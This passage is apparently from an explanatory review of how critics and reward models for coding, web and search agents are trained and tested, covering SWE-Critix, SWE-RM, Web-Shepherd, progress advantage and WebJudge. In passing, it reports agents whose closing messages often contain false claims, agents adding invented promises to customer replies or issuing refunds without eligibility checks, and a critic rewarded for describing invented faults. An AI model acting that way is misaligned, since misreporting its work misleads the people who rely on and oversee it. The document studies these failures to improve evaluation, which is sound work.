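OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites the 0.69 for survival and the 0.58 for merge as evidence that survival is the better training signal. But that gap appears only among critics that also learned the rubrics. Without rubrics, the figures are 0.65 and 0.64. The two labels also measure different things on different sets of segments (1,083 with survival labels and 1,547 with merge labels), and one may simply be easier to predict. The results support the combination of survival, rubrics and the strict threshold more than they support survival by itself.

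The rubrics lowered the AUC for merge by 0.06 and raised it for survival by 0.04. With about a thousand test segments, each AUC has a sampling error of roughly 0.016, and probably more because the segments come from only 386 conversations. The gain on survival is therefore far from certain, and the evidence for the loss on merge is at least as strong. On SWE-bench, adding rubrics did not change the AUC of the merge critic (0.64) or the strict survival critic (0.62). The rubrics helped most clearly when critics had to choose between several attempts at the same task.

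Rubrics help with one label and hurt with the other, possibly because several rubric items concern the user's reaction to a particular segment, and survival is also measured segment by segment. A merge label is the same for every segment linked to the pull request. Wang and colleagues found that requests for corrections or reversions were more closely related to survival than to merge.

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of label. Moving from the strict version of survival to the lenient one cut the AUC from 0.69 to 0.54, although most labels should be the same under both. Wang and colleagues count 3,673 segments in which every line survived, which would be over two thirds of those with a survival label. Partly surviving code may be much closer to failure than to success, or training on so few labels may give unstable results. Repeating each training run several times would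 help to tell these explanations apart. The lenient version had the highest AUC on SWE-bench, so it was not a worse critic in general.

Regression on the raw score did worst, at 0.51, barely better than chance, even though the raw score contains more information than a yes or no. Part of the reason may be the size of the penalty. If a critic predicts 0.95 for a segment whose code all disappeared, the penalty is 0.90 with squared error and 3.00 with cross-entropy. The success term would then have had less influence relative to the two dozen rubric terms, which still used cross-entropy.

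### SWE-Critix

Hu and Chong started with CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 coding runs on 51,000 issues, of which 155,000 were labeled as passing their tests and 103,000 as failing. One model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced all the runs in the OpenHands software. Hu and Chong removed runs that were longer than 64,000 tokens or that ended without a patch, about 16% of the total. Removing the long runs instead of truncating them avoided cutting off the user's request, but it also meant that the critic was never trained on the longest runs.

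They set aside a fifth of the issues for testing, along with every run on those issues. From each remaining issue that had both a passed and a failed run, they took one of each, which gave 5,195 pairs, or 10,390 runs. The first training stage used these pairs, and the second used about 109,000 other runs, half passed and half failed. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, already writes out its reasoning before it answers.

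Before training, Hu and Chong needed examples of good reasoning about runs. They asked GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, to compare the two runs in each pair, because earlier research had found that language models judge better when they compare two items than when they assess one.

Comparing a failed run with a successful one can show what the failed run missed. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. One agent corrects the leap-year rule. Another catches the error and returns an empty date, and its patch fails the tests. Someone who reads only the failed run sees a tidy edit and no more crashes. Comparing it with the successful run makes it obvious that the second agent never corrected the leap-year rule.

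For each run, GPT-5.5 summarized what the agent did, described its mistakes using a fixed list of types, and explained why the run succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong then edited these analyses so that each made sense on its own, because the finished critic would see only one run at a time. Some of the insights may still depend on the other run, and a critic can learn to imitate the style of such an insight without being able to reach it from a single run.

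The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For a run x and an analysis y that ends in a verdict, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The training loss adds up how improbable each token of the analysis is under the model, given the run and the tokens before it. The YES or NO at the end is one token among many, so most of this training teaches the model how to write an analysis. Three passes through the 10,390 examples took about 15 hours on 128 Huawei Ascend processors.

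The second stage, reinforcement learning, needs no written examples. The critic reads a run, writes its own analysis and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of +1 if it answers YES and the run passed its tests, or NO and the run failed them. Any other answer, including one without a readable verdict, earns −1. Hu and Chong used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples eight answers per run and compares each reward with the group's average:

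advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes everything in the correct answers, including their reasoning, somewhat more likely, and everything in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that run, so training concentrates on runs where its verdicts differ. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. One pass through the data took 533 hours, about 22 days, again on 128 processors.

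### What each stage changed

The two stages corrected different faults. Fine-tuning eliminated the base model's unreadable answers and trained it to answer NO, so it caught 62% of the failed runs instead of almost none. But the fine-tuned model also rejected many good runs, and only 49% of the runs it marked as failures had actually failed.

Reinforcement learning mostly corrected this tendency to reject successful runs. On the 43,445 test runs, the final critic gave 5,404 more correct verdicts than the fine-tuned one. Of these, 5,159 were successes that the fine-tuned critic had rejected, and only 245 were additional failures caught. The critic still got better at telling successes from failures, since simply accepting more runs would have made it miss more failures. But for someone who wants to catch bad work, the 22 days of extra training bring little beyond fewer false alarms.

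The test runs come from three collections of software tasks, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith, and the overall figures hide large differences between them.

| Task collection | Successes recognised, before and after RL | Failures recognised, before and after RL | Accuracy, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 46%, 67% | 64%, 52% | 52%, 62% |
| SWE-rebench | 69%, 79% | 76%, 77% | 71%, 78% |
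| SWE-smith | 71%, 92% | 56%, 61% | 66%, 82% |

On R2E-Gym, reinforcement learning (RL in the table) made the critic worse at recognising failures. Balanced accuracy rose only from 55% to 60%, so much of the ten-point gain in accuracy came from accepting more runs. Hu and Chong suggest that the critic had too few R2E-Gym runs to learn from.

They have not yet trained a critic by reinforcement learning alone, so it isn't clear how much the GPT-5.5 analyses contributed. Results from another field suggest that the written examples may matter less than the reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two stories was better. Before this training, the model agreed with the reference 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO, a reinforcement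 learning method, raised it to 83.2%.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) examined what makes this kind of training work, using verifiers that choose the one fully correct program among two to five candidates. At 1.5 billion parameters, a verifier trained on answers prepared in advance scored 23 percentage points lower than one trained by GRPO on its own fresh answers, and it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. At 14 billion parameters, the gap was under 7 points, and training on prepared answers took about a fifth of the compute. Small critics therefore seem to have the greatest need for training on fresh answers. Learning only from correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, lowered scores by around 12.6 points on average at every size.

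The same order of stages also works for a smaller critic. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a critic with 4 billion parameters, on human-verified step labels, using supervised learning and then reinforcement learning.

### Single-token critics for coding agents

A critic can also learn from test results to output only a verdict, as the SWE-Gym critic did with its single YES or NO token. Besides its tasks, the R2E-Gym project developed one grader that reads a run without executing the code and another that runs tests. SWE-RM is the most thoroughly studied single-token critic. Shum and colleagues trained it on runs by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models, applying the ordinary next-token loss only to the verdict. For a run that passed its tests, the loss is −ln P(YES).

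In these experiments, the critic's ability to pick the best attempt improved up to about 25,000 training runs and only slightly after that. Its scores continued to separate good runs from bad ones more clearly up to 100,000. The mix of successes and failures in the training data mattered less for ranking. On runs by one agent, AUC was 0.805 with two successes for every failure and 0.778 with eight failures for every success. The source of the tasks had a slightly larger effect, with an AUC of 0.814 for training on SWE-rebench alone and 0.776 for SWE-Gym alone.

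Shum and colleagues also measured how many test runs fit in the critic's context window. Only 12.5% fit in 32,000 tokens, the usual limit for earlier critics of this kind, while 88.3% fit in 64,000 and 99.5% in 128,000. Runs on difficult tasks tend to be long, so a short window excludes the runs where the critic's grade would be most useful.

SWE-RM ranks runs only a little better than its predecessor, the SWE-Gym critic. Across three agents, its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for the SWE-Gym critic, and the difference for any one agent was at most 0.03. SWE-RM improved more in how well its scores worked as probabilities and in picking the best of many attempts.

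### Score-only and reasoning critics compared

Comparing SWE-RM with SWE-Critix comes close to isolating the effect of writing an analysis before grading. Both start from versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and learn from test results on roughly 100,000 coding runs or more, but only SWE-Critix writes an analysis first. SWE-Critix answers only yes or no, so its AUC, with ties counted as half, equals its balanced accuracy of about 0.75. That is at the bottom of SWE-RM's range. The two critics were tested on different runs, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but there is no sign of a large advantage from reasoning. SWE-Critix could probably rank runs better by answering several times and averaging the verdicts, but this would take several times as much compute.

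*Aletheia* makes a more controlled comparison, but on short programs rather than agent runs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers to write either a brief explanation or a long reasoning trace before choosing a program, with different limits on length. The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over four test sets, with the cost of each training step in brackets. Random guessing would score 32.1%.

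| Parameters | Brief, 4K tokens | Long, 4K | Long, 8K | Long, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.4% ($0.59) | 37.8% ($1.21) | 42.6% ($2.49) | 44.4% ($7.81) |
| 7 billion | 50.1% ($2.07) | 51.3% ($3.56) | 56.8% ($7.18) | 65.1% ($15.10) |
| 14 billion | 54.3% ($9.46) | 62.7% ($8.56) | 68.9% ($14.90) | 80.5% ($36.99) |

At the same limit of 4,000 tokens, long reasoning added no more than 2.4 points for the two smaller verifiers and 8.4 points for the largest. The 7-billion-parameter verifier benefited from long reasoning when the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens, but each training step took seven times as much compute as with brief explanations. A developer with a small critic and limited compute may therefore do better without long reasoning.

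Long reasoning helped on some kinds of wrong programs and hurt on others, which the averages don't show. When the wrong programs were nearly right, passing at least 70% of their tests, long reasoning at 4,000 tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's score from 38.6% to 46.7%. When the researchers altered the programs to mislead the verifier, long reasoning lowered its score from 52.2% to 44.0%. The brief and long verifiers also started from different base models, which may account for some of the differences. The programs averaged only 200 to 300 tokens, while an agent's run can be more than a hundred times longer, and finding the relevant part of a run is a different problem from working out what a short program does.

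Raychev and colleagues compared judges that answer at once with judges that reason first, using stories instead of code. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges' preferences were used to train story-writing models, the judges that answered at once produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the reference. When the judge and writer each had 4 billion parameters, the writer's peak rating was 961 with the judge that answered at once and 803 with the reasoning judge, on a scale like the one used for chess players.

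The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the training method could explain the reversal just as well as the reasoning. The reference model, trained on Reddit votes, also answered without reasoning first, like the answer-only judges, and may have shared some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Even so, a developer who plans to train agents with a critic shouldn't choose between the two kinds based only on accuracy on stored runs.

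The two forms also need different data. A score-only critic can learn from any run with a label, and the OpenHands design extends this to runs with only behavioural labels. A reasoning critic can use the same outcome labels during reinforcement learning, but Hu and Chong first obtained thousands of analyses from a stronger model. However, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that score-only critics with a new scoring layer may generalise less well, because the layer gives the language model a task unlike the one it was originally trained for. Single-token critics such as SWE-RM avoid this mismatch without writing reasons, since they still predict the next token.

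Score-only critics are faster, because they read the run once and stop, while a reasoning critic must then produce its analysis token by token.

Reasoning critics give a person clearly more informative feedback. SWE-Critix describes what the agent did, what went wrong and why. The OpenHands critic only gives probabilities for a fixed list of behaviours. It might report a high chance of insufficient testing, but it can't identify the change that the agent should have tested. It also detects some behaviours much better than others. Measured against o3's labels, its AUC was 0.94 for loops, which leave an obvious pattern in the record, but 0.70 for ignored instructions and 0.66 for misused tools.

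But a written explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. During reinforcement learning, SWE-Critix received +1 for a correct verdict whether the fault described in its analysis was real or invented. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite several studies that found no causal link between a model's written reasoning and its final answer, though the lack of a link seems less common in models trained to reason at length. Hu and Chong have so far evaluated only the verdicts, but plan to examine whether the analyses are coherent and supported by the runs. Until then, a reviewer can use an analysis to decide where to look, but should check it against the run before relying on it.

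## Training critics that grade each step

A grade for a whole run can be correct and still miss a serious mistake. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund, and the agent pays the right amount without checking whether the order is eligible. The run succeeds because this order happens to be eligible, but the next customer's order may not be. A critic that grades each step can mark the unchecked refund as a mistake. Training such a critic requires labels for single steps, which are much harder to obtain than test results for whole runs.

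### Mistakes that a final verdict can miss

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested prompted judges on this fault and five others. The agent works at a simulated support desk, where it must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by editing one step of a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer is identical to the one in the correct run.

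A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected anything, because it read the same text for the faulty run as for the original, and it flagged the originals just as often. Mohammadi exposes this with a measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

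The judge that read only the reply caught none of the faulty runs. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

Most critics of whole runs read the steps, so what they miss depends more on what their developers ask them to judge. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model still caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Training on outcome labels could do more harm than asking a narrow question, because a correct refund issued without an eligibility check is labeled "success".

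Checking each step did not catch every fault either. In 50 runs the agent added an invented promise to its reply, using one of four wordings. The step-checking judge caught one wording in all 8 of its runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Real faults also seem harder to spot than these edits. When the 14-billion-parameter model was the agent, a rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 test runs, so a small model may need training before it can grade steps.

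When a run fails, the outcome label doesn't show where the failure began. The agent shopping for a desk lamp might set a price limit of 15 dollars at its second step, which hides the 18-dollar lamp it should buy. It may then search sensibly for another thirty steps, but the label marks all of them as part of a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, divides each task into about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. An outcome check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth.

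### Web-Shepherd's checklist

*Web-Shepherd* adds a practical reason for grading steps. An agent can't book a non-refundable plane ticket eight times and keep the best booking, so a critic has to judge the click before the agent makes it. The project trained critics with 3 and 8 billion parameters to do this for web agents.

The step labels come from human demonstrations. Annotators wrote and carried out tasks for 50 websites, producing 851 tasks with complete records of their actions. GPT-4o turned each task and its demonstration into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. It combined small actions into broader ones, so setting two filters became a single item, "filtering". An agent that sets the filters in a different order can still get credit.

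Each human action is a positive example. For negative examples, several language models proposed actions at the same point in the task, and the developers kept up to five that differed from the human's choice. An action can differ from the human's and still be correct, such as typing a camera's name straight into a search box instead of clicking on the box first. The developers wrote rules to remove such cases, although some probably remain. The final data had 9,473 chosen actions and 30,960 rejected ones.

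The critic learns to write a checklist for a new task and to grade a proposed action against it. To grade an action, it reads the task, the checklist, the earlier steps, the current page and the agent's stated reasoning, then writes a short assessment and marks each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". Training uses the same next-token loss as the first stage of SWE-Critix, applied to both the assessment and the marks.

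To turn the marks into a score, the developers use the probabilities behind them. For a checklist with L items,

score = (1/L) · Σₗ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

where the sum runs over the items. Suppose the lamp is in the cart and the agent is considering two actions, clicking "Place order" or announcing that it has bought the lamp. The checklist has three items, and the critic is certain that the agent has found lamps with a USB port and put the cheapest in the cart. For the last item, completing the order, it gives the click a 0.8 chance of "Yes" and 0.2 of "In Progress", which makes 0.9. It gives the announcement 0.1 and 0.4, which makes 0.3. The click scores (1 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.97 and the announcement 0.77, so the agent should click.

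Scoring actions with the critic's probabilities works much better than counting its marks. When the 8-billion-parameter critic wrote one assessment and the developers counted its marks, it preferred the human's action at 67% of test steps. Using the probabilities from a single assessment raised this to 79%, and averaging them over five assessments raised it to 86%. Counting marks allows only a few different scores, so candidates probably tie often.

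### Web-Shepherd's results

The developers tested the critic on 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step it had to pick the human's action from five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table pools the published percentages over all steps and tasks. A task counts only if the grader picked the human's action at every step.

| Grader | Checklist | Steps right | Tasks with every step right |
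|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 36% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 51% | 10% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | Reference | 80% | 49% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | Its own | 79% | 47% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | Reference | 85% | 61% |

The most quoted result, 85% of tasks with every step right, comes from the WebArena part of the test, which has only 20 tasks.

The trained critic's lead over GPT-4o probably overstates how much better it judges progress. Some of the same models proposed the rejected actions in both the training and test data. The human demonstrations had no stated reasoning, so language models added it afterwards. The critic could therefore learn to recognise the style of a human action with reasoning added later, which GPT-4o had no chance to learn.

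A test with live agents avoids the problem because the same agent proposes all the candidates. On 165 WebArena tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 39 by itself and 57 when the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd critic chose each action from up to five proposals. It completed 40 when GPT-4o-mini was the grader and used the same kind of checklist. A stronger agent based on GPT-4o completed 52 tasks by itself and 65 with Web-Shepherd, but only 44 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so a poor step grader can make an agent do worse than it would with no grader.

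The critic's mistakes often came from looking only at the current page. In one case, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the save button the agent needed. It also invented checklist items, such as a visit to a customer review section that the site didn't have. No action can satisfy such an item, so it distorts the score at every step.

### Why a pairwise loss may discard the checklist

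Developers often train reward models on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, which asks only that the better item score higher. For a chosen action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻ on the same page, it is

loss = −ln σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r is the critic's score. If the chosen action scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The loss is the same if they score 102 and 101.

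*Web-Shepherd* compared a 3-billion-parameter critic trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to one trained on the same data to generate judgements. The Bradley-Terry critic did worse, especially on WebArena, which was outside the training distribution. The developers found that this critic made poor use of the checklist and responded less to progress on the task.

The form of the loss may explain this. Both actions in a pair come with the same checklist, so anything the checklist adds equally to both scores cancels out. The critic can also lower the loss by learning any other difference between chosen and rejected actions. In this training data, clicks were more common among rejected actions than chosen ones, and scrolls were less common. A critic that preferred scrolls to clicks would get some pairs right without using the checklist, but this preference might not help on another site. Training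 the critic to generate judgements makes this shortcut less effective, because the critic has to predict a mark for each checklist item and incurs a loss for every wrong mark, even if it ranks the two actions correctly.

A critic trained with the Bradley-Terry loss does not necessarily ignore the checklist, and this comparison covers one model size and one dataset. The shortcuts might stop working if the rejected actions were more varied.

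### A chain of decisions for search agents

Splitting a judgement into small questions can also help a grader check how an agent used its evidence. Suppose a search agent correctly answers "1945" and cites three web pages. If all three pages copied the same report, the agent has only one source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 runs of a commercial search assistant whose answers had all passed an outcome check. In a third of the runs, the cited pages traced back to fewer than two independent origins.

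Their critics read the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and then decide up to six things in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a real and relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do these documents have independent origins?
4. Do the sources agree, and if not, did the answer notice the conflict?
5. If they agree, does the answer claim no more and no less than they support? If they conflict, does it say which source holds which view?
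6. For a conflict, does the answer give more weight to reliable and recent sources?

The chain stops at the first question the answer fails, and that question's number becomes the label. An answer that passes every question it reaches gets the label 7.

This design produces several training examples from each run. A run that fails at the third question supplies two passes and one failure, so 4,607 runs became 17,477 examples. Ordinary runs would have supplied very few examples of the later questions. In one set, the first question had 2,636 examples and the one about attributing a conflict had 72. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewrote answers on real sets of documents, and added documents where they needed a conflict or an independent source. They had to disguise the added documents because a simple rule based on date format, text length and missing web clutter found 90% of the undisguised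 ones with no false positives, and a critic could have learned the same rule.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the supervised examples, they used answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and kept only those that matched the labels. The table shows the share of 1,160 test runs for which each critic gave exactly the right label, from 1 to 7.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
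|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 42% |
| Supervised only | 55% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 74% | 77% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 84% | 83% |

The 32-billion-parameter teacher scored 52%. Only one of the 22 untrained configurations compared beat the 4-billion-parameter critic. It used a model with 320 billion parameters and scored 87%. Training the critics by reinforcement learning on ordinary runs instead of the constructed data lowered their accuracy by 13 points at 4 billion parameters and 20 points at 8 billion.

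These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the critics perform. Human experts removed test cases where they disagreed with the verdicts of frontier models, so the test lacks the cases that are hardest to agree on. Errors also accumulate over a chain of questions. A critic that is right 95% of the time on each of five questions gets all five right only 77% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Finally, the critics break their own verdict into steps, not the agent's behaviour, so they can show that an answer ignored a conflict between its sources, but not which search the agent should have made.

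### Progress advantage

Another way to grade steps is to compare two existing versions of a model. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour but penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version, the reference model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives a step score called the progress advantage from this process.

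In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better its expected result is than the average result from the same position. If training reaches its optimum, the trained model's probability π for an action a in situation s is

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, A is the advantage and β is the strength of the penalty. In other words, training multiplies the probability of good actions and shrinks that of bad ones. Taking logarithms gives

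A(s, a) = β · ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

To compute the score, a developer feeds the text of a finished run to both models and looks up the probability of each token the agent wrote. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the token scores ln 3, or +1.10. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, it scores −1.10. These scores leave out the constant factor β, which doesn't affect the ranking. A step's score is the average over its tokens, and the run's score can be the mean or the lowest of its step scores.

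An earlier formula used the same ratio to estimate the reward itself, but that works only when the agent's actions fully determine what happens next. They don't when the next step depends on a customer's reply or a tool's output. The ratio is still valid for agents as an estimate of the advantage, because the advantage already averages over what may happen next.

The signal needs no labels or further training. The developers used it to choose among eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. Compared with the average over all eight attempts, this raised the average success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma agent and from 54.7% to 62.1% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The best of three trained reward models reached 33.6% and 54.9%, but their training data came from user conversations and reasoning problems rather than these tasks.

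Results for predicting success were more mixed. On airline customer service, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across four agents, with only 50 runs for each. On retail customer service, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.72, while a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge reached 0.85 to 0.90 for three of the four agents. The best way to combine token and step scores also varied by task, and the developers chose one for each use, though a single fixed method still beat the other baselines.

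The method needs access to both models, and companies rarely release the exact version from which reinforcement learning started. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, developers using the true reference model could pick a successful attempt for each of 64 puzzles. Using an older base model, which is usually all outsiders can get, improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. Even with access to both models, the score reflects what the training rewarded. If the training rewarded refunds without an eligibility check, the forbidden step would get a good score.

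### Agreement with people on single steps

The most detailed evidence on how well models match people at grading individual steps comes from prompted judges, not trained critics. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent over 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels on desktop runs. They recorded a step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table shows the models' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") at their highest reasoning setting.

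| Question about a step | Agreement between two people (κ) | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The models recognise a completed subgoal almost as well as people do, but they are much worse at judging progress, which is what a step critic most needs to do. Ambiguity in some cases, such as an edit that adds a feature and also introduces a bug, can't explain most of the gap, because people agree with each other fairly well on progress. The models also judge subgoals feasible too often. Annotators judged the subgoal impossible at 15.3% of steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so at only 5.1%. The cheapest model is also furthest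 behind on progress, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to grade steps with a small model without special training.

A judge can also mark the right step for the wrong reason. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had open-weight models look for errors at each step of customer-service and data-analysis runs. The judges saw only the run up to that step, as they would when supervising a live agent. Three experienced data scientists, who could see the whole run, then assessed 1,131 flagged steps. Their agreement on a sample that all three assessed was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ.

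| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | Wrong to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The three judges together placed 844 flags on the right step, and about a third of those flags had a poor explanation. A developer who trains a critic to imitate such critiques would therefore teach it many bad explanations, even after removing every flag on a wrong step. Pisupati and colleagues suggest using the human marks to train a second model that filters the critiques.

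The annotators looked only at flagged steps, so the percentages don't show how many errors the judges missed. But GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning correctly located 362 errors and Qwen3 located 216, so Qwen3 missed at least 146 real errors, despite having the best percentages in the table.

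## Agreement with human reviewers

Developers often test a critic by measuring how often it agrees with people's verdicts on an agent's runs. The result is hard to interpret unless they also measure how often people agree with one another. A critic that agrees with experts on 85% of runs may be as good as an expert if two experts also agree on 85%, but not if they agree on 95%. In a fair test, therefore, at least two people independently judge each run that the critic judges.

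The test should report κ as well as raw agreement, to correct for agreement by chance, and it should show whether the critic's errors are wrong passes or wrong fails. A critic and a second reviewer may each disagree with the first reviewer on one run in ten. If the critic passes runs that the first reviewer failed, while the second reviewer fails runs that the first reviewer passed, the critic can't replace the second reviewer.

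Most benchmarks measure a critic's agreement with a settled label, which annotators reach by voting or discussion, but measure human agreement between individual reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each grade 94% of runs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of runs. A critic that matches the settled label on 91% of runs would seem more accurate than the reviewers, although it makes 50% more errors than either of them.

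Few published tests meet all of these conditions, and even AgentRewardBench had a second annotator for only a small part of its runs.

### WebJudge-7B and its larger partner

WebJudge-7B, a critic with 7 billion parameters, appears to agree with human reviewers more often than much larger judges do. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. An automatic judge called WebJudge agreed with these labels on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o, 85.7% when it used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, and 87.0% when it used WebJudge-7B.

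WebJudge works in three steps. A language model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the screenshots that score at least 3. Finally, it uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions to judge whether the run succeeded. WebJudge leaves out the agent's closing message because Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contain false claims.

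WebJudge-7B does only the middle step, and a larger model still lists the requirements and gives the verdict. Its developers trained WebJudge-7B on screenshot descriptions and scores from four larger models. For the 87.0% result, the model doing the other two steps was most likely o4-mini, since Xue and colleagues group that result with their o4-mini results. The figure therefore measures the small and large models working together.

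The published rates are detailed enough to calculate how many errors of each kind the judge made. For OpenAI's Operator agent, people marked 184 of 300 runs as successful and WebJudge-7B marked 177, and they disagreed about 41 runs. The judge must therefore have passed 17 failed runs and rejected 24 successful ones. The table gives the same calculation for all six agents, about 1,800 runs in total.

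| | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge-7B with a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 83.6% | 85.7% | 87.0% |
| κ | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Failed runs passed | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Successful runs rejected | 11% | 23% | 22% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini agree with human reviewers at similar rates, but GPT-4o is too generous and o4-mini too strict. The WebJudge-7B version is almost the same as o4-mini in both agreement and strictness, as expected if o4-mini gave its verdicts. Letting the small model select the screenshots removed 24 errors out of 258. This is a useful improvement for a model that does the most repetitive part of the work, but it is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

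Xue and colleagues trained the small model on runs by three of the agents and kept the other three for testing.

| Agent | Runs used in training? | Successful, according to people | Agreement, o4-mini | Agreement, WebJudge-7B version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Yes | 30.7% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Browser Use | Yes | 30.0% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Yes | 29.0% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
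| Agent-E | No | 28.0% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | No | 56.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Operator | No | 61.3% | 83.7% | 86.3% |

With WebJudge-7B, average agreement with human reviewers was 88.0% for the agents in its training data and 86.0% for the held-out agents. The held-out agents were probably harder to judge, since agreement also fell with o4-mini alone, from 87.2% to 84.1%, and o4-mini had no such training. WebJudge-7B's advantage over o4-mini was larger on the held-out agents, so the results don't suggest that it had merely learned the habits of familiar agents. However, all six agents attempted the same 300 tasks. If the training runs came from those tasks, as seems likely, WebJudge-7B had already seen the websites and the requirements.

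Xue and colleagues also don't report how often the first two annotators agreed, so the result can't be compared with agreement between humans. When they tested the judges on AgentRewardBench's runs, the small model, WebJudge-7B, was no longer ahead on every measure. Its precision was 75.7%, compared with 82.0% for o4-mini alone, although o4-mini achieved this by rejecting many more of the successful runs.

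### A test on phone agents

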